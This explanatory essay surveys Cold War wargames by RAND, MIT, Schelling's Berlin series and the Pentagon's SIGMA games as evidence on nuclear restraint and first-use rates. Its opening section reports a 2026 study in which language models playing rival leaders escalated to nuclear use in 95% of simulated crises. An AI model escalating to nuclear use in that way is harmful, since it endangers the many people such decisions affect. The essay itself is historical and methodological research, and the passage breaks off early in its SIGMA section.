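# Cold War professional wargames as a record of nuclear restraint and first use

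## What these games were and what counts as first use

A political-military game is a wargame in which teams play governments in a crisis and decide policy, while umpires work out the results. American officials, military officers and academics played many of these games during the Cold War, and in a good number of them the players could choose to fire nuclear weapons. Some of the records are now open to the public.

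Those records now also serve as a human comparison for studies that put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. He concluded that the nuclear taboo, the proposed moral norm that makes nuclear use unthinkable, was "no impediment" to escalation. The figure usually quoted from the study is nuclear use in 95% of games. Whether that rate is unusual depends on what people did in comparable games.

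### How a Pentagon game ran

The main organiser was the Joint War Games Agency, an office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that dates from 1961. The Studies, Analysis and Gaming Agency later took over its work. McHugh (1966) reports in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a handbook for students at the US Naval War College, that German officers, officials and arms manufacturers had already played political-military games between the world wars. McHugh traces the American version to techniques that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took up from RAND, a research corporation that worked for the air force.

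Preparation usually took two to three months. The agency's staff wrote a scenario, a paper describing a plausible chain of events that ended in a crisis, and other departments contributed to it. The agency also invited them to suggest topics, draft scenarios and sponsor games, according to CIA's *Intelligence War Games*, a set of internal comments from 1965.

The players then split into teams, typically of five to ten people. Blue played the United States and sometimes its allies, and Red played the Soviet Union or another communist opponent. Some games were larger. The *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, from a 1964 game on Vietnam, lists three teams of about 15, including a Yellow team that played China.

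Each team read the scenario, argued about it and wrote down what its government would do, militarily and politically. The papers went to Control, the umpire team, which compared them, decided what had happened, moved the game clock forward and handed out a new situation. Each such round is called a move. Most games had three to six moves over three or four days, though the pace varied. McHugh gives four to six days as the normal length, and the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes three moves over a working week. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public event on the Vietnam games of the 1960s, explained that the story inside those games usually covered two to four months.

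Control had a great deal of discretion because no table could show how Moscow would answer an ultimatum. In the older naval games that McHugh describes, umpires worked out damage from tables. Around 1916 a dreadnought battleship had a "life" of twenty hits from twelve-inch guns, and another table gave the chance of a hit at each range. In the Cold War games, Control could bring a nuclear decision closer or delay it by deciding how badly the conventional fighting was going. So when players never chose to use nuclear weapons, the umpires' decisions may be part of the reason.

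### Who played, and what the files hold

Players in the Vietnam games included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; John McCone, the director of the CIA; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and General Curtis LeMay of the air force. But many of the games had two levels of players. McHugh describes working teams that discussed strategy and then conferred with more senior officials, who could spare only a short period each day. According to a CIA memorandum on EPSILON I-62, a Berlin game planned for September 1962, the senior players were to meet for an hour a day to guide their teams. (That game also had a second Blue team at the American military headquarters in Europe, playing alongside Blue in Washington.) A senior official listed as a player may therefore have given only a few hours of guidance, while less senior people did most of the work on each move.

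Other games had no top-level players. SIGMA II-65 used officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank, while the agency ran its senior or cabinet-level games three or four times a year. A rate of nuclear use among colonels and their civilian counterparts may not hold for the people who would advise a president.

At the end the players met to discuss what each side had done and why, and the agency recorded this critique. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* is a good example of a full file. Its first volume is a fact book that the players received before the game. The second contains the opening scenario, the teams' messages and Control's updates to the scenario. The third contains a list of participants, a commentary, transcripts of the senior critique and of a film summarising the game, and extracts from the working-level players' critique.

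That inventory does not include transcripts of the teams' discussions. The messages show what a team decided, but the reasons come mostly from the critique, held after the players knew the outcome. The surviving record of the seniors' critique is also longer than the record of the critique by the people who worked on the problem all week. These sources are therefore better evidence of whether anyone used nuclear weapons than of why teams held back.

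### From threat to detonation

Counting nuclear decisions requires separating free-play games from scripted exercises. In free play, the teams decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In a scripted exercise, the planners have already written nuclear release (the authorisation to fire) into the scenario so that staffs can practise the procedures.

In IVY LEAGUE 82, a 1982 government exercise, nuclear use was planned in advance. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* quotes a Joint Staff memorandum saying that the exercise would involve "a nuclear strike ... on targets in North America". The United States would then simulate retaliation using options from the SIOP, its plan for nuclear war. Because the plan required nuclear use, the result is not evidence about restraint. Counting such an exercise with free-play games would inflate the apparent rate of nuclear use.

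In free play, conventional fighting crosses the nuclear threshold when any side detonates a nuclear weapon against an opponent. The first such detonation in a game counts as first use. Nuclear use is tactical if it hits forces in the theatre of war and strategic if it hits an opponent's homeland.

Suppose, for example, that Blue and Red are fighting over a strait. On the first move, Blue warns that it will defend the strait by any means it has. On the second, it puts its bombers on alert and sends nuclear warheads to forward bases. On the third, Blue's field commander asks for permission to use them, and the Blue team agrees, but only if Red's army crosses a certain river. Red's army stops short of the river. If Control ended the game here, it would count as a game without first use, because no one has used a nuclear weapon. If Red instead destroys part of Blue's fleet in the strait with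 one nuclear warhead on the fourth move, that is tactical first use by Red. If Blue replies with a nuclear strike on a city inside Red's borders, that is strategic use, but the first use is still Red's.

The rule is strict and loses information, since a team that granted release gets the same score as a team that never discussed nuclear weapons. Scoring how close a team came would be worse, because that judgment depends on who is reading the file, whereas Control had to announce a detonation and both teams had to deal with it.

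The denominator, the number of eligible games, is harder to settle. An eligible game is a free-play game in which at least one side had nuclear weapons and the situation made using them a live option. The base rate is the share of eligible games in which first use occurred, and the reference class is the set of games chosen for the comparison. Eligibility depends mainly on what counts as a "live option". Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used 26 games to study nuclear restraint. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, asked whether restraint in one of them, an MIT game called POLEX I, was puzzling at all. Pauly's appendix describes the scenario only as a "Poland crisis". Such a crisis might have set off a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, or it might have resembled Hungary in 1956, when NATO forces watched from their side of the Iron Curtain while Soviet troops put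 down a revolt.

Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, asked former players about situations taken from the games. In one, presumably from POLEX I, the Polish leader Gomulka died and two wings of the Polish Communist Party took up arms against each other. American policy in the game did not aim to pull Poland out of the Soviet bloc, and all six respondents from that game thought a direct clash between Soviet and American power was unlikely. If this was POLEX I, it is doubtful that the game belongs in a count of nuclear decisions, and counting doubtful games without first use lowers the base rate.

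### Why use games as evidence at all

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Researchers therefore have no later crises in which leaders used these weapons to compare with those in which leaders held back. Wargames provide examples of decisions that are missing from the historical record.

The games also supply records that historians can use. Governments guard their real nuclear deliberations, and much of that material never goes through the normal declassification process. Game files have been easier to declassify. Ludvik, drawing on Pauly's appendix, explains that the sensitive parts of a game file are facts about the real world, such as what a weapon can do, rather than the players' decisions and arguments. Historians can therefore have access to an official's reasons for not using nuclear weapons in a game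 even when the same official's advice in a real crisis remains secret.

Players know nothing real is at stake, so they may choose differently than they would in office. Even Anderson (2022), a former Pentagon policy official who wants leaders to play more of these games, accepts in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that simulations "cannot possibly replicate this type of real-world pressure".

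Barringer and Whaley's survey is the best contemporary evidence of how involved players felt. MIT had run nine games between 1958 and 1964 with 148 senior participants, and 82 of them replied, by interview, questionnaire or both. Of the 77 who rated their involvement, 50 chose "extreme, intense", 23 moderate and 4 low. Of the 25 people interviewed in person, 19 could recall at least the purpose of the game and the crisis in it, in some cases up to six years later. One interviewee described the strain of watching "live people who are your peers" cope with the problem under professional pressure to perform well.

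So the players took it seriously. That does not mean that they behaved as they would have in a real crisis, and the survey has some evidence that they did not:

| Compared with what they would normally have expected of themselves | More | Less | No different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted aggressively (79 answers) | 25 | 10 | 44 |
| Were willing to take risks (77 answers) | 25 | 9 | 43 |

Most noticed no change, but among those who did, more than twice as many reported becoming bolder as reported the opposite. If nuclear decisions shifted the same way, games would overstate how readily officials would use nuclear weapons, and restraint in a game would be somewhat stronger evidence of real restraint than it first appears.

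This is uncertain, because the two questions did not mention nuclear weapons and people can misjudge their own aggression. Barringer and Whaley thought that without real penalties, people would decide in much the same way but might well reach different decisions. For example, they thought players might take more risks or give less weight to weapons technology. Those two effects could push nuclear use in opposite directions.

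When asked what had been unreal about the games, 38 of 74 respondents named the way Control, the umpires, guided events, including its handling of time. No other complaint was nearly as common, not even the lack of real stakes, a well-known weakness of wargames.

MIT ran both the games and the survey, and the survey's preface acknowledges the risk of bias. Of the 148 participants, 95 were researchers or teachers and 53 worked in policy or staff jobs. Their intensity is decent evidence that an educated adult can become absorbed in an imaginary crisis, but weaker evidence about a cabinet-level official who took part for an hour a day.

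## RAND's two Cold War games of the 1950s

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions each built a game about the politics of the Cold War and called it the Cold War Game (COW). The mathematicians' version led to nuclear war more than once, while the social scientists played theirs four times and never used a nuclear weapon. The political scientist John Emery compared the two games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), drawing mostly on RAND's archives.

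### The mathematicians' version

Olaf Helmer, Alexander Mood and J. O'Connell guided the mathematicians' work and hoped to test real strategies. Helmer reasoned that if one player followed a set American strategy and the others reacted roughly as real countries would, the outcome should predict the consequences of that strategy. Mood wanted such tests to be repeatable, which required fixed rules and numbers. Political experts could help build the model and supply its data, but Helmer did not want them to use their intuition once play began. He described the player as "something like an analogue computer", which takes in stimuli and produces strategic decisions.

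The game covered nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. Each player represented a centre of power, rather than a single country as the designers had first considered, so that the players could run all nineteen countries between them. Players traded, negotiated alliances and tried to gain control of more countries. They could use underground organisations to sabotage a rival's military effort, start strikes or overthrow a government. They could also acquire foreign bases, move forces in peacetime, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. One full game took two weeks, and the players could see each other's boards throughout.

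A hydrogen bomb attack had a fixed cost to the target. Emery reproduces the table of losses:

| Type of attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: attacker has taken no hit that year, and target took none the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

A quarter of the target's effective population also went into emergency service the next year. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the worst one counted.

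These rules could reward striking first. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital and neither was hit the year before. Under the first two rows, the country that attacks first destroys 50 of its rival's units. Its rival has now been hit, so the reply destroys only 30. The attacker ends with 70 units and the victim with 50, and the attacker also keeps more of its people and forces. Under the third row, the order of attack would make no difference, but the surviving papers do not explain when that row applied.

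Emery's account contains no rule for winning. The closest it comes is an exchange between Helmer and the only political scientist among the players, who complained that the game left no room for real political action. Helmer replied that the game was full of politics by the player's own description of international politics as a struggle to preserve, extend and subvert governmental authority. A player who saw the game that way would probably have tried to accumulate countries and resources, whether or not anyone announced a winner.

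In one early play, recorded in committee minutes of 17 May 1954, the United States and the Soviet Union both opened with hydrogen bombs. The third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both countries. The final round began in the present, covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out.

Emery writes that the game went nuclear "multiple times", but he describes only these two cases. He does not say how many times the game was played or which side fired first, so we cannot calculate a rate of nuclear use from his account. RAND recorded the whole two-week game but no longer had a machine that could play the recordings.

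### The social scientists' version

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt, of RAND's Social Science Division, designed their game as an answer to the mathematicians. They thought culture, psychology and emotion mattered most in international relations, and that nobody could reduce these to numbers.

In both games, players played top officials of the United States, the Soviet Union and several Western European countries. Most teams had to act as they thought their governments would, but the American team could follow whatever strategy it judged best, even if no administration would have adopted it.

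Teams had no fixed list of moves. They submitted written decisions to referees, whose job was much like that of Control in the later Pentagon games. The referees decided whether each move was feasible and who would hear about it, and they could leak part of it or pass on false information. They could reject a move that they judged unreasonable given the country's past decisions, or one that relied on weapons the country did not have. They could also take the game back to an earlier move and try a different one. A separate group called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines, riots and the deaths of important people.

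The division played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two plays lasted only a few days and were partly tests of the design. The third lasted four weeks in the summer of 1955, and a dozen RAND staff spent about half their time on it. The fourth lasted all of April 1956, and its 13 team members did little else that month. Three senior State Department officials also took part.

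These games had no victory rule either. Play ended when the participants agreed to stop or the referees ended it, and everyone then discussed the strategies. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) valued the method for teaching, trying out strategies and finding questions that needed more research.

According to Goldsen's assessment of the fourth play, the Soviet team modernised its forces but followed an outwardly peaceful foreign policy, which divided NATO. The European allies did not want to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics would still make sense in the future, and the players became increasingly aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The French team changed its commitments so often that it exasperated the Americans. The allies also worked out the conditions on which the United States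 might share nuclear weapons with Europe. The players thought about nuclear weapons a good deal, but mainly as a problem within the alliance.

W. P. Davison, a RAND researcher, described the effect on players in a 1958 summary of the division's work. Some of them had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in their publications or teaching and criticised Western leaders as timid. Once they had to make policy in the game, they usually found themselves just as cautious as those leaders. Davison attributed this to a "crushing responsibility" that made the game exhausting at times. He also thought players judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

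### Emery's argument from emotion

Emery thinks the realism of the social scientists' game explains its restraint. Both groups worked at RAND in the same years and discussed war in the same abstract, technical language, and he found no explicit moral argument about war in the records of either game. He argues that if self-interest or fear of retaliation were enough to prevent nuclear use, both games should have stayed below the nuclear threshold, but only the social scientists' game did. He says its realistic roles and consequences made the players feel the weight of their decisions, and this engaged their moral judgment even though they never expressed it in moral terms.

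He takes his idea of moral judgment from Aristotle, who held that good choices depend on the details of a case and do not follow from general rules. He draws on David Hume for the idea that morality needs sympathy with other people. The mathematicians' table showed deaths only as percentages, so on this view players had nobody to sympathise with.

The weak step is the claim that self-interest would have produced restraint in both games. Self-interest depends on what a player stands to lose. In the mathematicians' game, a country could absorb a hydrogen bomb and keep at least 60% of its population and 70% of its forces, and under some conditions the side that struck first came out ahead. A purely selfish player might well bomb in that game and hold back in the other, where no table put a ceiling on the damage. (The table comes from a document dated 1955, so the rules may have been different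 when the superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs in or before May 1954.)

Emery accepts that, in a single game considered alone, self-interest is at least as plausible a motive for restraint as ethics. He also acknowledges that it is "not certain why" the mathematicians used nuclear weapons so readily. He suggests that they may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been pushing it to see what would happen.

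Davison's account is the best evidence for the argument because it compares the same people in two settings, so different personalities cannot explain why a person wrote boldly and then played cautiously. But it compares playing a game with writing about policy, and cannot show how those people would have behaved in the mathematicians' game. Davison was also hardly neutral, since he went on to direct a political game at MIT, which later adopted the RAND method.

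Feeling responsible is also different from feeling moral concern for the victims of a bomb. Davison tells of a graduate student, a staunch Democrat, who played the United States in the MIT game and burst out afterwards that he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state. Such sympathy for the man who has to decide could make a player cautious without any thought of the people under the bomb.

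*Command and Control*, Jeremy Antley's essay in Real Life on RAND's wargames, describes intense reactions even to abstract games with cardboard pieces and tables of combat results. The RAND mathematician Robert Specht called the experience of playing a wargame "traumatic". Nobody seems to have recorded what the mathematicians felt when they dropped hydrogen bombs in their game, so the claim that they felt little is an inference from what they did.

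### Other differences between the two games

The two games also had different kinds of players. Dayé's *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (2020) traces the two divisions to different intellectual traditions. Helmer had studied with logical empiricists, philosophers who took logic and the natural sciences as their model of knowledge. Speier, Goldhamer and their colleague Paul Kecskemeti had all known the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who held that people's social position shapes their ideas. The social scientists' fourth play also included working diplomats. These differences do not prove that mathematicians are quicker to use nuclear weapons, but they make it very hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the players, because each division largely tested its own design on its own kind of people.

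Victory rules explain less, because neither game is known to have had any, but the players' incentives still differed. In the mathematicians' game, players could accumulate countries and commodities, and the player who occupied two bombed superpowers must have seen that as success. In the social scientists' game, players had to defend their reasoning to colleagues at the end, which gave them a good reason not to act recklessly.

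The range of available moves is a stronger explanation. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, noted that players in rigid games cannot normally explore alternatives that the designers left out. In the mathematicians' game, the hydrogen bomb was one of a limited set of moves, and its results were known in advance. The social scientists' players could try almost anything a government could do, including many ways to delay or negotiate. Their referees could also reject unreasonable moves, and a surprise hydrogen bomb attack in the first round would probably have been hard to justify to them. Emery does not report that the referees ever blocked a nuclear attack, but players who knew the rule may not have proposed one.

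The Soviet team's peaceful policy in the fourth play matters even more for a count of nuclear decisions, because it raises the same doubt as the Polish crisis in POLEX I about whether the play belongs in the count. The longest and best-staffed play in the series would then be evidence of how a quiet Cold War might go, but weak evidence of how people behave when they are losing a battle.

Finally, four plays are a very small sample. If one in three games of this kind led to nuclear use, four in a row would still pass without it about 20% of the time. If only the two longer plays count, the chance is 44%. Both figures treat the plays as independent, which overstates the evidence they provide, because several people took part in more than one. The social scientists' record is therefore compatible with a fairly high underlying rate of nuclear use.

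### What RAND found when it varied the design

RAND ran three more crisis games in the 1960s, which help test the idea that realistic role-play produces restraint. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) describe three imaginary European crises in which players made decisions for the American and Soviet governments and could escalate to tactical nuclear weapons or general war. People from both earlier projects took part. Helmer played in at least one of the games, and Harvey DeWeerd, who had been on the Western European team in 1956, wrote two of the scenarios.

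These players escalated a good deal. Averch and Lavin thought the players may have gone faster and further than real governments would, partly because of how the games were structured. All messages between the two sides had to go through Control, so ambassadors could not talk privately. A diplomatic note tended to look weak unless a military move accompanied it. The American teams usually began with small steps, then jumped to a much higher level of violence when the Soviet team matched each one. In one game the Soviet team was ready to accept American terms, but Control changed a third country's behaviour so that the crisis could continue.

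The setting also pushed the players towards escalation, since the United States had publicly committed to defending each area and was at a military disadvantage there. Averch and Lavin left the results of the games to later reports and did not state whether anyone used a nuclear weapon, so these three games cannot be included in a count of first use. They suggest that realistic roles are not enough to keep a crisis calm. Restricted information also cannot fully explain nuclear use, because the players in the mathematicians' game could see each other's boards and still bombed each other.

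RAND's two games, played within about two years of each other, produced repeated nuclear use in one and none in the other. Their designs differed in too many ways to show which feature mattered most, but a game's design can clearly change the rate of first use. The rate also depends heavily on which games are counted. A count limited to games in which teams play governments would leave out the mathematicians' version and start with up to four plays and no first use. A broader count would add at least two plays with first use and an unknown number without.

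## The MIT games and Schelling's Berlin games, 1958 to 1964

Between 1958 and 1964 Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at MIT, ran nine games modelled on the RAND social scientists' game. In 1961 Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and threats, ran games of the same type about Berlin for Kennedy administration officials. The organisers' accounts describe no nuclear detonation, but the circumstances varied widely. In one game, about a crisis over Poland, the players had little reason to think about nuclear weapons. In another, about a war in Vietnam, players fighting Chinese troops considered using tactical nuclear weapons and decided against it.

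### From playing a minister to arguing as a committee

POLEX I, the first MIT game, lasted three days in the autumn of 1958 at Endicott House, near Boston. Its scenario was a coup against the Polish government. Bloomfield expected the crisis to reach the United Nations, so he added teams representing groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to the American, Soviet and East European teams. There were ten teams, and the players took on roles. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, recalled foreign ministers "striding in and out of one foreign office after another".

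In September 1960, Bloomfield worked with Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where Schelling was on the faculty, on POLEX II, which dropped most of the role-playing. The game had an American team and a Soviet team, each with seven players. On each team, only the chairman, the military adviser and the rapporteur, who kept the record, had fixed jobs. The American players were to treat themselves as a planning board that recommended moves to the president. Bloomfield explained in *The Political Exercise* (1961) that they did not have to copy the Eisenhower administration or guess what either candidate in that year's election would do. They argued for what they themselves thought the United States should do, and their decision as a committee became the move.

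The change was incomplete. The Soviet team still had to behave as Moscow probably would, and one American seems to have ended up as "President" anyway, with a style Bloomfield found "satisfactorily distinctive". But he saw no particular benefit in giving players separate roles when the purpose was to compare strategies. He thought roles belonged in teaching games, where students need to see how a government reaches a decision.

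The meaning of a decision not to use nuclear weapons depends partly on whether players act as particular officials or as a committee of equals. A player who holds back while imitating a cautious secretary of state may only be portraying the role accurately, while one who holds back in a committee of equals is closer to giving a personal judgment. However, a committee can also block a bold proposal that one of its members would have carried out alone. Americans made the Soviet side's decisions in every version, so that side's restraint is evidence of how cautious American experts thought the Soviet leaders were.

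### Poland

Bloomfield had worried that a game about Poland, Berlin or Formosa (Taiwan) might be over in five minutes if one side had no real alternative to committing its strategic forces. POLEX I did not end that way. He concluded that such a crisis need not lead to hostilities if the teams acted as their governments probably would. He also thought that organisers should not rig a game by removing the military option, because that would artificially inhibit the players.

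His condition about faithful copying explains much of the result, because players who copied the government that had stayed out of Hungary would stay out of Poland too. Bloomfield's description of the problem also strengthens the case that the Polish question in Barringer and Whaley's survey came from POLEX I. An American team that was not trying to detach Poland from the Soviet bloc had nothing to gain by using a nuclear weapon, so the game provides almost no evidence about nuclear restraint.

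### POLEX II and the missing month

POLEX II began with a revolt against a pro-Western government in an underdeveloped country. The rebels wanted to end corruption, inefficiency and foreign interference, and communists had no important influence on them at first. Their leader had asked the American ambassador for support but did not get it. When fighting broke out, the Soviet Union backed the rebels at once, and the government called the revolt a Soviet conspiracy and asked Washington for help. Bloomfield did not name the country, but Barringer and Whaley's survey includes an armed revolt against the Shah of Iran that matches it closely.

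The teams had four moves, each lasting about a third of a day, and no direct contact with each other. Both tended to avoid a strategic confrontation. That frustrated the organisers, who wanted to study whether governments would commit military forces in a worsening crisis. So overnight, between the third and fourth moves, the umpires advanced the game clock by thirty days. When the players returned, both sides' positions had eroded so badly that they had to consider sending in their own forces, and the game ended in hostilities.

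Bloomfield acknowledged that if the teams had kept their contingency plans up to date, Control would have had much less freedom to push them to the brink of war. One umpire thought the crisis might have developed by itself over a longer game, and that Control had accelerated it rather than invented it. Some players called the jump useful, and others said it made the game feel less real.

The former players seem to have had their own doubts. Barringer and Whaley's survey, based on the final reports of the first eight games, recorded that American and Soviet forces had both intervened directly in the Iranian game. About four years later, when asked whether that was likely in such a crisis, all eight former players who answered said no, while 12 of the 60 other respondents said yes. The former players may have blamed the umpires for the outcome or simply expected real governments to manage better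 than they had.

Bloomfield had put a military adviser on each team and another in Control so that they could estimate how a war was going and play could continue after the first shots. He judged the experiment a success, but the game ended before anyone had to deal with a losing battle. POLEX II therefore shows that two teams of cautious players could be manoeuvred into a fight within three days, but not what they would have done with nuclear weapons once the fighting had begun.

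### DETEX

The three DETEX games come closest in the MIT series to a fair test of nuclear use. They had 18, 21 and 23 senior participants and were part of a deterrence programme for Project Michelson, which the US Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California, sponsored. According to the full title of the final draft, *DETEX* (Bloomfield 1965), the games dealt with naval weapons systems during crises. MIT also ran a student simulation on the same subject, described in *EXDET I* (Roos and Whaley 1964).

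According to a sentence Ludvik quotes from the appendix to Pauly's study, the designers had tried "to maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of using small tactical nuclear weapons, but the American "policy makers" never saw how nuclear bombing could effectively deter further attack.

The quotation probably describes the DETEX game behind one of the survey's questions, although it does not identify the game or give the scenario. In that game, North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam, the South counterattacked successfully, and communist China then intervened, which led to a major military confrontation between the United States and China. Barringer and Whaley offered their respondents the alternatives that the players had considered: take no direct military action, use tactical nuclear weapons against the Chinese troops, or fight them with conventional arms only. The American side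 in the game chose conventional arms.

This was probably DETEX I, though the survey does not name the game each question refers to. Only nine former DETEX I players replied, which rules out any question answered by ten or more former players of a game. If each question came from a different game, and the Polish and Iranian questions belong to the two POLEX games, the remaining candidates are civil war in Angola, renewed war between Israel and Egypt, and Vietnam. Of these, only the Vietnam question lists nuclear weapons among the options. Vietnam is also the most natural setting for a navy project on deterring an attack.

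If the Vietnam game was DETEX I, it is much better evidence than either POLEX game. American and Chinese forces were fighting, and the designers had made the nuclear option as tempting as they could. Someone raised it, and the team turned it down. Even if the Vietnam game was not DETEX, its players still considered first use during a war and decided against it.

It also matters that the opponent was China, which had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate unless the scenario was set some years ahead, as MIT scenarios sometimes were. MIT played this game before its final exercise in late 1964, and China tested its first bomb only that October. The Soviet Union did have nuclear weapons, and the American players may have doubted that it would stay out, whatever the designers had done to lower the risk.

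The players in the quoted sentence doubted that the bomb would be useful. A small nuclear weapon can destroy a body of troops, but they wanted to stop the next attack and could not see how the bomb would do that. Pauly coded the passage as ambiguous, while Ludvik thinks it could plausibly count as a practical objection. Neither reading requires a nuclear taboo or rules one out, since a player who finds nuclear use repugnant can still give a military reason in front of colleagues. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* raises this possibility about the RAND games.

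The stated reason may not be the participants' own. Ludvik introduces the sentence as their explanation, but it refers to the American "policy makers" in the third person and shows knowledge of the designers' intentions, so it reads more like the organisers' summary. Such a summary is good evidence that the team did not use the weapons, but weaker evidence of what each member was thinking.

Barringer and Whaley also asked people who had not played the Vietnam game what the United States would do. Of 60 who answered, 50 expected a conventional response and 8 expected tactical nuclear weapons. All eight of the game's former players expected a conventional response, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The answers show that only a minority of MIT's players generally expected a nuclear response, so the team's choice was not peculiar to its members.

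The survey's other scenarios included a communist subversion campaign in Burma and the use of a United Nations force in a world that was disarming. Neither these nor the Angolan war gave an American team an obvious reason to fire a nuclear weapon, so counting all nine MIT games as decisions against nuclear use would greatly overstate the evidence for restraint.

### Berlin, September 1961

Berlin was a more dangerous subject. The western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany, and in August 1961 the East German government began to build the Wall around it. The Western powers had about 12,000 or 13,000 troops there, far too few to hold out against the Soviet army, and NATO's plans for defending the city ultimately rested on nuclear weapons. If the crisis had turned into a war, American leaders would have had to decide early whether to use them.

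The administration played through the Berlin crisis while it was still going on, so Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, uses Camp David as an example of how games can help leaders during an emergency. Hoover's archive entry, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), describes a game on 8 to 11 September with four moves and two teams of about four players each, drawn from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department. A second game followed at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October.

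In August, Nitze (1961), the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, attached a list of proposed participants to a paper, and the names show how seriously officials took the idea. For the White House, he listed McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Carl Kaysen, the Harvard professor Henry Kissinger and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. From his own office, he listed Henry Rowen and John McNaughton. Schelling appears among the people who would run or observe the game. But these people were invited at most. The list has more than twenty names, and two teams of four had room for about eight players. According to Ludvik, McNaughton did play in Schelling's games, and Bundy took part in the wider set of games that Pauly studied.

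The fullest first-hand description of such games comes from an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. The speaker, very probably Schelling, was recalling the games of the early 1960s as a group and did not go through the September games move by move. Usually an uprising broke out in East Germany and Soviet forces moved in to suppress it. Berlin was caught in the middle, and the Soviet side found some reason it needed to take the city over. The Americans then had to rescue or reinforce the garrisons, for instance by sending troops down the autobahn with orders to keep moving, clear any obstacles and fire if fired upon.

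He called these "games of chicken". Each side tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other. Speed often mattered more than size, and a platoon that arrived within a day could achieve as much as a larger force that came later.

Control introduced "lots of mischief", including false information about what the other side was doing, to make the teams act more aggressively, but this "rarely worked". The first such game he joined was supposed to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, because the organisers expected a war in Europe to go nuclear very fast. After many games, little had ever happened at that headquarters, and the wars "rarely got close, even to any kind of use of nuclear weapons".

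His word "rarely" allows for some first use, and he gave no number of games. His recollection supports a low rate of first use but isn't enough to calculate one.

He gave two reasons for the caution. One was a strong convention that American and Soviet soldiers must not shoot at each other, because once uniformed forces did so under orders, that was war, so Red teams preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops. The other was the temperament of the players, senior officials of the time who, he said, "couldn't even in a game bring themselves to be the least bit reckless", and who assumed that the Soviet leaders were much the same.

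Because the umpires tried and failed to start a fight, this caution is more impressive than restraint in a game where nobody pushed. But the umpires in POLEX II did start a fight, by changing the situation so that waiting was seriously harmful. False reports, by contrast, leave a cautious team free to wait and check. A Berlin game in which the garrison was running out of food might have gone differently. Averch and Lavin's players at RAND did escalate a good deal in European crises where Control kept up the pressure.

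Another game from the same period gives a reason to doubt that plans alone would have led the players to escalate. American, British, French and West German players tested an agreement that set out in advance what the allies would do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, they agreed that it had mainly shifted their argument from what to do next to which stage they were in.

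### How realistic were Schelling's games?

In October 1962 some of the same officials dealt with the Cuban missile crisis. Ludvik, citing Pauly, quotes McNaughton as saying that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". In this version, a man who had experienced both the games and the crisis vouches for the games' realism, which makes their lack of nuclear use better evidence about real leaders.

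The story also circulates in a longer version, in which a colleague answers McNaughton that, no, Schelling's games show how unrealistic the crisis is. In this version the games are still artificial, and the real crisis has come to feel like one of them. An official who feels that way might take risks in office that he would take in a weekend game at Camp David. The reply was presumably a joke, but it shows how little McNaughton's remark establishes. He was comparing how the two experiences felt, and a game can reproduce the arguments and the lack of sleep without reproducing the decision to fire.

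The larger difficulty with the Berlin games is that the teams seldom let American and Soviet troops shoot at each other. War over the city could well have led to nuclear use, but the teams seldom reached the point where a commander would have asked for nuclear weapons. The chance of first use in such a game is the chance that serious fighting starts, multiplied by the chance that someone then uses nuclear weapons. If fighting started in one game in five and half of those wars went nuclear, first use would occur in one game in ten, and ten games in a row would pass without it about 35% of the time. The Berlin games are good evidence that senior officials in 1961 were unlikely to let serious fighting start. The Vietnam game is better evidence about whether players would use nuclear weapons once fighting had started, because its players were already at war with China when they turned the weapons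 down.

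## The SIGMA games on Vietnam, 1962 to 1967

The Joint War Games Agency ran the SIGMA games on the war in Southeast Asia, with far more senior people than MIT could gather. Published accounts describe no nuclear detonation. Players considered nuclear weapons in both 1964 games and came closer to using them in the second. In that game, an American commander asked permission to fire them, Control ruled them out at one stage, and the Blue team ended up arguing about whether to use them on China.

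### From Laos to a peace settlement

The first game, in February 1962, was about Laos, which North Vietnam was using as a route into the South, but the fighting in the game spread to Vietnam. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote the Red team as saying it meant "to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing.

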